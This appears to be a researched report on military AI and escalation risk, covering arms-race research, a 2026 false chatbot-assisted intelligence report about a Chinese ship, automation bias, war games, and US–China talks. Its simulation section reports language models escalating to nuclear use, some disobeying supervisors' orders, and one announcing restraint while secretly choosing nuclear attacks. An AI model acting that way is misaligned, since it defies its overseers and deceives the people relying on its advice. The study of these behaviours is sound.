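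Rendall and colleagues discuss a different race, to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build it. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race, but they fear that American policy could provoke one. Companies provide most of the money in this field, so even an intense race between laboratories might leave defence budgets unchanged.

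### Whether arms races cause wars

Wallace found a strong link between arms races and war. In his data, 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 3 of the 71 that did not. Critics objected that he had counted the world wars many times, once for each pair of countries that fought. Diehl repeated the study in 1983 with different rules and found that 3 of 13 arms races led to war (23 per cent), compared with 9 of 73 other cases (12 per cent). With only 13 arms races, one fewer war would have lowered the first figure to 15 per cent.

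In 1997 Susan Sample tested several definitions of an arms race on several sets of disputes. She concluded that arms races make a dispute more likely to end in war, though by much less than Wallace had claimed. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that researchers should determine whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. A direct link would mean that the build-up pushes states into war, perhaps because one of them attacks before it falls behind. With an indirect link, the build-up might worsen relations, and the worse relations would then lead to war. The link would be spurious if hostility caused both the arming and the fighting.

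*Just Part of the Game?* (2011), by Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl, found that arms races happen mostly between established rivals, and that they are associated with a higher risk of war mainly in those cases. This suggests that much of the danger comes from the rivalry rather than the weapons. The United States and China are already rivals, so a true arms race between them would be the more dangerous kind, but avoiding one would not resolve their dispute over Taiwan.

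Rider's later article, *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013), treats races as a costly way for states to show each other how strong they are. He found that races are most likely where stakes and uncertainty are high, as in territorial rivalries or soon after a new leader takes office. Taiwan provides the stakes, and AI adds to the uncertainty. AI is also badly suited to showing strength, because a state can parade a robot but cannot reveal how good its software is without helping the enemy defeat it. Two states might therefore keep building for longer before either learned how strong the other was.

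### Attack and defence

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, because each side then gains by moving first. When defending is easier, both sides can arm and feel safer. Whether AI favours attack or defence is unsettled, and the best evidence supports both views.

In Ukraine, drones have mostly helped the defender on land. Scharre said in an 80,000 Hours interview that soldiers can no longer gather for an assault unseen, which helps keep the front static. Satellites and better analysis also make it harder to prepare a surprise invasion. In 2022, for example, the United States published Russia's invasion plans in advance. A landing on Taiwan would need a huge and visible gathering of ships, so this evidence suggests that AI should make a landing harder.

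At sea, large ships are vulnerable to explosive boats that cost far less. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on such boats and sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. They would threaten both a Chinese invasion fleet and American ships coming to Taiwan's aid. In cyberspace, attackers have the advantage today because they need only one weakness, while defenders have to cover all of them. AI could reduce that advantage by finding the weaknesses first, provided that defenders repair them.

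The largest disagreement is about nuclear forces. Some analysts fear that AI will let a state find its enemy's submarines and mobile launchers and destroy them in a first strike. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures to defeat even a very intelligent system. Even if he is right, a government that believed its missiles were vulnerable could still be tempted to fire early in a crisis.

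Uncertainty about which side is stronger is itself dangerous. Two governments can count each other's tanks and decide not to fight, but they cannot compare their swarm software. Scharre thinks the only sure way to learn whose is better is to "fight them and find out", and that people tend to overestimate what AI can do. If both governments make that mistake, each could enter a war expecting to win. Kempkey and colleagues think the effect of faster military AI on the risk of a great-power war depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

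## The false AI-assisted report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report wrongly stated that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used an AI chatbot to identify the cargo. Officials discovered this only shortly before the operation was due to start, and called it off. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. No other reported use of military AI seems to have brought American forces so close to a confrontation with China.

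### What CNN's sources described

All the public evidence comes from anonymous people who spoke to CNN. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passage that attributes each claim to its sources. Four sources said the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and one other source said military aircraft were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

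CNN described its sources as familiar with the episode, which could mean that they took part in it or read about it afterwards. The military has neither confirmed nor denied their account. US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence originated, answered CNN's questions. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) says they "declined to comment", but other summaries say they did not respond.

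CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The public does not know the ship's name, its destination, the date of the incident, or whether the boarding party was minutes or hours away. Nobody has said who approved the operation. The chatbot is also unidentified, and could have been a commercial or government product. A former senior official told CNN that the difference is small, because the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

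### Reactions in Washington and China

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations within days. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They wanted inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to the records of this incident and of the school strike in Minab. They also asked whether other serious AI targeting failures had gone undisclosed. No inspector general appears to have published findings by early December.

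As the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, Warner can see a good deal of classified material. But the letter relies on "public reports" and refers to a "potential" AI hallucination, meaning a false output that a model presents as fact. It adds political weight to CNN's account but no new evidence.

The senators blamed a policy of putting fast adoption ahead of governance. The dates are consistent with that, since Hegseth's AI strategy, issued in January, called for giving three million personnel leading AI models at every level of classification. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* adds that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. But no one has shown that the strategy led this analyst to use a chatbot. Rivalry also plays a part, since officials justify the hurry by saying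 that the United States might one day have to fight China and must not fall behind.

China's public response was mild. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted two Chinese experts and no government official. Shen Yi of Fudan University said the case showed why the two countries need ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises. Xi was due in Washington four days later, which may explain the tone. The ship's crew may also have noticed nothing, and Beijing may have learned of the plan from CNN.

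### From the manifest to the boarding party

The table follows the error through the steps that CNN's sources described. The right-hand column is an assessment of where a person could have caught it.

| Step | What happened | How a person could have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest | No error reported at this point |
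| Question | The analyst asked a chatbot to assess it | Ask a specialist in nuclear equipment as well |
| Answer | The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo | Check the answer against the manifest |
| Write-up | The analyst used AI again to produce a standard intelligence report | State in the report that a chatbot had identified the cargo |
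| Distribution | The report circulated across the military | Ask for a second source before sending it on |
| Preparation | Forces planned the interception and aircraft took off | Verify the report before committing forces |
| Last check | Officials looked into the report and found the chatbot's role | They did stop it |

The Jerusalem Post credits the analyst with discovering the problem, but the passage that Slashdot reproduces clearly states that other officials discovered it when they "dug deeper" into the analyst's work. If the analyst had caught the mistake, the case would provide little evidence about the military's checks.

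How hard the error was to catch depends on its type. If the chatbot invented an item that was not on the manifest, anyone who opened the manifest could have quickly seen the mistake. If it misread a real item, such as a pump that could serve either an oil refinery or a uranium plant, only an engineer might have noticed. CNN's sources call the failure a hallucination, which could mean either.

Putting a chatbot's guess in the standard report format probably did the most damage. Mehta (2026), in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*, notes that officials routinely rely on this format. They do so because it normally means that a trained person has weighed the sources. A reader had no way to tell that this report was different.

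Some invented numbers show how wrong such a reader could be. Suppose that one suspicious cargo in 1,000 contains nuclear components, and that a chatbot flags 95 per cent of the real ones and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 cargoes it will flag about 21, of which only one is real, so each alarm has less than a 5 per cent chance of being right. If a second check with the same accuracy also flags the cargo, the chance rises to about 69 per cent, but only if that check is independent of the first. If AI rewrites its own finding as a report, the finding looks more reliable, but the chance stays below 5 per cent. The chatbot's use of both public and secret information did not count as confirmation either, because a single program had interpreted both.

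Intelligence agencies already knew that chatbots needed checking. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reports in its headline that they thought such a model should be treated like a "crazy, drunk friend". One of CNN's sources said the ship report was not the intelligence community's only hallucination. A shortage of people to check the output may be part of the reason such errors get through. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who oversaw Project Maven when it began, said the targeting career field had withered over two decades of counterterrorism. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

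### What experiments show about automation bias

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, a 1999 paper by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, demonstrated automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's advice. In its experiment, people did a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had its help missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were working perfectly. The analyst seems to have made the second kind of mistake, acting on a wrong answer when better evidence was available.

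*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest experiment on the problem in a security setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. After giving a first answer, some received advice from what they were told was either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how competent the adviser was said to be. Participants could then keep or switch their answer, and the researchers used the switches to measure how much they deferred to each kind of adviser.

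How much people relied on AI depended partly on how much they knew about it. Those who knew least were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overrate their grasp of it. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected their reliance.

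If soldiers behave in the same way, giving chatbots to three million people with only a short course on how to use them could move many from mild distrust to overconfidence. Thorough training would help. But soldiers may well behave differently, since the participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, judging pictures that had a right answer. An intelligence analyst has professional training and more time, and can look for other sources. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin have taken a step towards filling this gap in the evidence by comparing military cadets with the public.

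Automation bias can explain only the first half of the incident. The officers who received the report apparently did not know that a machine was involved, so they could not have trusted it too much. They trusted a colleague and the report's format. A line saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have made some of them rightly suspicious.

### A path to war or an ordinary mistake

Those who see the incident as a warning of war can point out that the error passed from a chatbot to an armed boarding party without anyone checking it, and that the ship belonged to a nuclear-armed country. A clash would have been inadvertent escalation, since neither the analyst nor the officers wanted a fight with China. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes a similar danger at a higher level of command. It argues that governments mostly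 worry about AI launching nuclear weapons, but that AI elsewhere in the command system could give leaders false confidence in the information they rely on.

The claim that the report almost started a war is harder to support. The boarding would have had to go ahead, and then either the crew would have had to resist or Beijing respond with force. Worse mistakes have ended without fighting. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which US intelligence had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency, and killed three Chinese journalists. China protested furiously and suspended military contacts, but did not retaliate with force. In *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification*, a critical newsletter article, Brittiney V (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US special forces boarded a vessel in the Indian Ocean in late 2025, seized Chinese-made components that officials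 believed were for Iran's missile programme, and let the ship go. That vessel may not have been Chinese, though, and China's military is far stronger now than in 1999.

False reports about Chinese ships can also arise without AI. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it, and it spent about three weeks in international waters while the governments argued. Inspectors then searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. The 2026 case is similar enough to show that the underlying weakness, acting on a confident report about cargo no one has seen, existed long before chatbots.

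CNN did not report why the officials took a closer look, so it is unclear whether human checks "worked" in 2026. If the rules require someone to trace the sources before any boarding, the checks worked, although late. If one officer happened to be curious, the next false report may get through. Catching one error also doesn't show how many others were missed, and the remark that hallucinations had happened before suggests that there were some.

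AI makes the old problem larger, because an analyst who can produce four times as many reports at the same error rate will also produce four times as many false ones, and the number of people checking them may not grow. Brittiney V quotes another of CNN's sources as saying that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". The incident is good evidence that a chatbot's mistake can cause armed forces to move against a rival power, but weak evidence that such a mistake would lead to war.

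### What less time would have changed

A person asked the question and sent out the report, and other people planned and cancelled the operation, so this was not hyperwar. They had time to cancel the operation because ships are slow. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers 30 nautical miles in two hours, so unless it was about to reach port, taking two hours to verify the report would have put the military at very little disadvantage.

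An air-defence crew has no such margin. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook American fighter jets over the Red Sea for a threat. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, it fired two missiles at two of them between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., hitting one and narrowly missing the other. A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed friendly markings on a contact others had treated as an incoming missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the investigation's finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes. By then both missiles had already reached or passed their targets. People were in charge throughout, but the correct information reached them too late to help.

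The Chinese ship would have been in similar danger if software had passed the chatbot's finding directly to an armed drone overhead that had standing orders to disable any vessel carrying nuclear components. No one would have needed to assemble a boarding party, and officials would have had no time to question where the report came from. The drone could have fired within minutes, and a two-hour check would have found the error after the attack.

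Faster analysis need not mean a faster operation, however. If the chatbot cut six hours of work to one, a specialist could have used the five hours saved to read the manifest. In 1993 it took weeks to establish what was aboard the *Yinhe*, which gave diplomats time to arrange an inspection. Chatbots can speed up a report without reducing the time a commander has to question it, provided that commanders do not use all the time saved to act sooner.

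## What war games and AI simulations show about escalation

Officials had time to check the false report about the Chinese ship. Nobody knows what would happen if two large forces of autonomous weapons met and no one had time to check anything, because no such battle has taken place. Researchers have studied the problem with war games, in which people play the commanders, and simulations, in which language models do. They have learned a fair amount about how people react to losing machines and how chatbots behave in a crisis, but much less about speed, the danger most specific to hyperwar.

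### How a flash war would work

In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre warns of a "flash war", in which opposing automated systems react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before people can intervene. He compares it to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs helped drive US share prices down within minutes.

Prices were already falling that afternoon, partly because of worries about Greece. One program then took 20 minutes to complete a sale that would normally have taken several hours, according to the regulators' report, which Scharre summarises in CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Other programs rapidly traded the same contracts back and forth, a "hot potato" effect described in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission,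 testified that the Dow Jones index lost 573 points, about 5.5 per cent, in five minutes. Prices in the futures market steadied only after trading there paused for five seconds.

The causes of the crash are still in dispute. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said he was at least partly responsible for the conditions that led to the crash. Scharre thinks several factors combined to cause it. If a manipulator helped cause the crash, the comparison with war is more worrying, because an enemy would have a strong motive to set off a rival's software on purpose.

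Regulators responded to the flash crash of May 2010 with circuit breakers. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that exchanges had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five. In war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'".

An imagined exchange between two drone fleets shows how automated retaliation could escalate. Blue and Red each have 200 armed drones near a disputed reef. Each fleet is programmed to fire at two enemy drones for every drone it loses. Three shots in four hit, and each round of fire takes three seconds.

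1. Interference disrupts a Blue drone's navigation, and it strays towards a Red ship. Red's software mistakes this for an attack and shoots the drone down.
2. Blue's software fires at two Red drones. Three seconds after the first loss, it has destroyed 1.5 of them on average.
3. Red's software fires three shots in return, and after six seconds Blue has lost another 2.25 drones.
4. Each round destroys half as many drones again as the one before. After 30 seconds Blue has lost about 103 and Red about 68.
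5. Blue's software also has an order to attack the ship controlling Red's drones if Blue loses half its fleet. It launches missiles at a ship with 150 sailors on board, while Blue's duty officer is still reading the first alert.

This would be inadvertent escalation, since neither government wanted a battle. The exchange grows because each loss leads to 1.5 losses on the other side, not because the software is fast, much as spending grows without limit in Richardson's model when each reaction is larger than the last. If both fleets fired only one shot per loss, the exchange would die out after about four losses in total, however fast the software was. Speed matters because it removes the chance to correct a bad order. If an officer took two minutes to approve each round under the original order, the fleets would need 20 minutes to reach step 5, long enough for one government to telephone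 the other.

Even an alert officer would find it difficult to stop. If Blue stopped firing after ten seconds, Red would suffer no new losses and its software would soon stop too, but Blue's officer does not know Red's orders. If Red's software is attacking every drone in range, Blue could lose its whole fleet by pausing. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that human involvement may only delay escalation unless something can halt all sides at once.

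Something like the first step happened during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. An American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its crew, after its software mistook the jet for a missile and the operator approved the shot. The next day another Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar. A Patriot later shot down a US Navy fighter as well. Two of the system's 11 engagements in that war were against friendly aircraft. CNAS notes that people could still halt the batteries, which prevented many more friendly deaths.

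### RAND's game about East Asia

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, explored these problems in a war game with human players, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future crisis in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces.

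An article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the moves. The United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser, to little effect. American and Japanese ships then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans.

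When the blockade failed, China began an unrestricted submarine campaign. It sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China then fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, and both withdrew. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

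RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in its war game. The players' moves are better evidence of misunderstanding than of speed. The Americans could not tell what a one-ship blockade was for, and China may have thought that attacking uncrewed craft carried little risk. A blockade and a submarine campaign also unfold over days or weeks, so officers would have had time to think. The game does not show whether they would have acted differently with even more time.

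RAND's comparison of different forces is more useful. It separates the question of who makes decisions from the question of who is in danger.

| | Mostly machines in danger | Mostly people in danger |
|---|---|---|
| People make most decisions | Escalation least likely (the US and Japan in the game) | Not a main feature of either side |
| Machines make most decisions | Not a main feature of either side | Escalation most likely (China in the game) |

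The drawback of the safer arrangement was that China set the pace and its opponents mostly reacted. RAND also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. Players used their autonomy settings to signal resolve, but RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially when the other side is signaling that it wants to stop. These findings come from one game in what RAND calls an exploratory study. The game shows that such a crisis could happen, but not how likely it is.

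### Losing a drone and losing a pilot

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested one part of this comparison more rigorously. He gave national security practitioners a crisis in which a rival shoots down a US military aircraft and asked them to write a response plan. He randomly assigned whether the aircraft was a drone or had a crew, and kept everything else the same. He repeated the games with different players and checked the results with survey experiments on military officers.

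The results supported his argument that states respond with more restraint when they lose a drone. He reasons that players should see less need to weaken the enemy or prove their resolve, and should feel less anger and desire for revenge.

Real events fit this pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In June 2019 Iran destroyed a US Navy Global Hawk drone, and The World (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. The drone cost $130 million, but President Trump stressed that "we had nobody in the drone". These incidents also differed in other ways, which is why the random assignment in Lin-Greenberg's games is valuable.

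Drones could still make war more likely overall, because leaders may send them on missions too dangerous for a pilot. Suppose two rivals have ten clashes over crewed aircraft, each with a 4 per cent chance of starting a war. The chance of at least one war is about 34 per cent. If drones halve the risk in each clash but triple the number of clashes, the chance rises to about 45 per cent. Lin-Greenberg's games measured how players responded to a loss, not how often they would send drones into danger. Restraint may also not last once crews are involved, since in RAND's game it ended when a crewed submarine got involved.

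### Language models as national leaders

War games with human players are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models as players. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises an early 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. Five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, made decisions for imaginary countries, and a model also generated the consequences. All five escalated significantly at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks.

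In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported similar results for 12 newer models. Models that reasoned at greater length were no safer, and some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with national security experts in a scenario set in 2026, involving a US carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The researchers also tested how a hypothetical AI-enabled weapon would affect the crisis. In an early version of the paper, the models' answers overlapped heavily with the experts' and looked quite different from random choices. That is a low bar, because a model can resemble experts more than random choices do and still be too quick to use force. Kenneth Payne, a scholar at King's College London, says the study found the models significantly more aggressive than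 the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

Payne (2026) has since run a more elaborate experiment of his own, *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both models forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game simulated an accident by replacing a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the choice was notified.

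At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates GPT-5.2's aggression. It reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule raised a less severe choice to the maximum. Gemini chose all-out war once.

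GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In games with no fixed end, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a known final turn, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of the games. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and some predicted a conventional attack just before it launched a nuclear one. Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. Even so, tests using only open-ended games would have badly underestimated the model's use of nuclear weapons in the games with deadlines.

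Opponents reduced their aggression after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. This is the most troubling result for anyone who might use a chatbot as an adviser, because a leader in a crisis needs to hear about concessions as well as attacks.

### Evidence of restraint

Only one of Payne's games ended without a nuclear attack. In that game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns in a crisis over an alliance, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing territory. In its games, Claude threatened strategic strikes but never launched one.

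League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found more restraint. The two analysts work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute and let the players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. At first, the players held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided even the demonstrations. Nuclear attacks began only after the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

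League and Dawson suspect that the goals written into a game cause much of the escalation. Others blame the models' training data, which contain a lot of writing about threats and deterrence. League and Dawson acknowledge that they ran each version too few times to settle the matter. Even if they are right, their result is not entirely reassuring, since a real government in a crisis usually has an objective, such as holding an island.

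Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, used far more runs and a much simpler task. He wrote 640 versions of a decision about military intervention, gave each to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 100 times and asked for a score from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade). The average was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. High public support raised the score by about 26 points, and a good chance of victory raised it by about 23. Of the downsides he tested, expected civilian deaths had the smallest effect.

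Two of his scenarios closely resemble a war over Taiwan. The model gave an average of 30 to invading a self-governing island that its own country claimed, and 43 to defending such an island against a neighbour. Averages for other models ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even models from the same company differed, since GPT-4o was almost pacifist and GPT-4o mini was not. Claims about how "AI" behaves in a crisis therefore make little sense unless they name the model.

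### What carries over to a real crisis

The wording of a game can push players towards war. Payne told some models that they led a rising power and that "this opportunity may not come again". Claude repeated that phrase to justify a strategic nuclear threat. It may have treated the phrase as an instruction rather than acted on a preference of its own. Running the same game a thousand times would not remove this problem, because it would only measure more precisely how one model responds to one set of instructions.

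Memorised history can also distort the results. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. A model trained on thousands of pages about Cold War strategy might similarly repeat a familiar nuclear crisis rather than respond closely to the one being simulated.

Payne suggests that models use nuclear weapons so readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. That is plausible, but human experts in war games also face few real consequences. Comparing models with experts in games therefore cannot show how either would behave in a real crisis, and there has been no nuclear war between great powers to check the results against.

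Payne's results with chatbots are also more relevant to systems that advise commanders than to the software that steers drones. The program that guides a Ukrainian FPV over its last 500 metres only recognises an object and follows it. Anthropic's Claude has reportedly already played a part in the Iran campaign, though in a different role and under different instructions from those in Payne's games.

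The studies cover three separate dangers, and they test them very unequally.

| Danger | Best evidence so far | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Speed: people cannot intervene in time | The flash crash and RAND's single game | Rival control systems fighting at full speed |
| Lower cost: leaders take more risks with machines | Lin-Greenberg's randomized games | Whether more clashes outweigh the restraint in each |
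| Poor judgment: machines misread a crisis or give bad advice | Many runs with language models | How commanders would use such advice under real pressure |

These dangers call for different remedies. Officers can require a pause before software retaliates, but a pause does little good if the AI adviser they consult never suggests a concession. Even a better adviser would not stop a leader from sending drones where he would never risk a pilot. Hyperwar would combine all three dangers, and CNAS (2021) warns that it could also make wars harder to end.

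People are especially valuable when orders are vague. Scharre points out in his 80,000 Hours interview that a commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not start a war, and trust them to work out what that means. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw a warning that the United States had launched five missiles. He judged that a real attack would involve far more, and reported a malfunction. He was right, but this one case does not show how often other officers would judge correctly.

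Militaries can use these studies to look for dangerous rules before combat exposes them. The United States could run its own drone software on both sides of a simulated battle and see whether officers could stop it. It would not have China's software to test, because, as CNAS notes, competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms. The studies also cannot show whether Washington or Beijing wants hyperwar, or whether either is arming because of the other.

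That gap matters even for a cautious military. If Blue fired one shot per lost drone in the imagined exchange while Red still fired two, each Blue loss would lead on average to 0.75 Red losses and then to 1.125 more Blue losses. The exchange would still grow, but more slowly. Blue would need to know Red's orders to tell how much restraint would stop it.

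## US–China and United Nations talks on military AI

Governments could remove some of that uncertainty by agreeing on what their software may do. So far the United States and China have agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and they have promised to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither has accepted a binding limit on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 Russia and the United States blocked the start of treaty negotiations at a United Nations conference in Geneva.

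### The nuclear statement of 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Afterwards both governments affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never made such a commitment before, though the United States, Britain and France had made a similar one in 2022.

The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves out software that interprets missile warnings, advises a leader or plans conventional attacks, although any of these could mislead the person who decides. American officials had gone further in February 2023, when they published a political declaration on military AI. It called for human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, which would have included much of the early-warning system. They removed the clause before other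 countries endorsed the declaration that November.

Biden and Xi did not arrange inspections or define human control, so neither country can check whether the other is keeping its promise. But both have their own reasons to keep it. Xi, for example, has purged generals he distrusts and is unlikely to let a computer program start a nuclear war. The promise is therefore fairly credible, but it did not require either government to give up anything it wanted.

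### Why the United States prefers voluntary norms

American diplomats have long argued that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. They add that a treaty's definitions could soon be out of date. A badly worded ban might also cover the guns that protect ships from missiles. Another worry is that a treaty would restrain the United States more than China, because journalists and Congress can expose American violations. Voluntary norms are weak because the states that cause most concern can ignore them. More than 50 countries endorsed the American declaration, but China and Russia did not.

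The United States has since turned down a voluntary text as well. At the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a non-binding call to action. In Seoul the next year, the United States endorsed the final text but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, both countries declined to endorse the text, which called for human responsibility, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it.

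The Trump administration's objection to international oversight of AI in general may explain that refusal, which a dislike of binding law cannot explain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May they agreed to start talks on AI, the first between the two governments since Trump returned to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They also endorsed "strategic stability", but Liu compares the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and finds that the governments meant different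 things by the term.

In Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese statement, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used the term "AI".

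Trump and Xi came closest to agreeing a limit on military AI at their November meeting in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the result on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from him, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

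The broad version of the commitment would rule out hyperwar, along with the automatic guns that navies have used for decades. The narrow version would allow hyperwar as Husain describes it, because he leaves humans the decision to start hostilities. A president could order an operation and let software make every decision after that. This account of the understanding comes only from the American side, from a minister who does not run the armed forces. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

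### The Geneva conference

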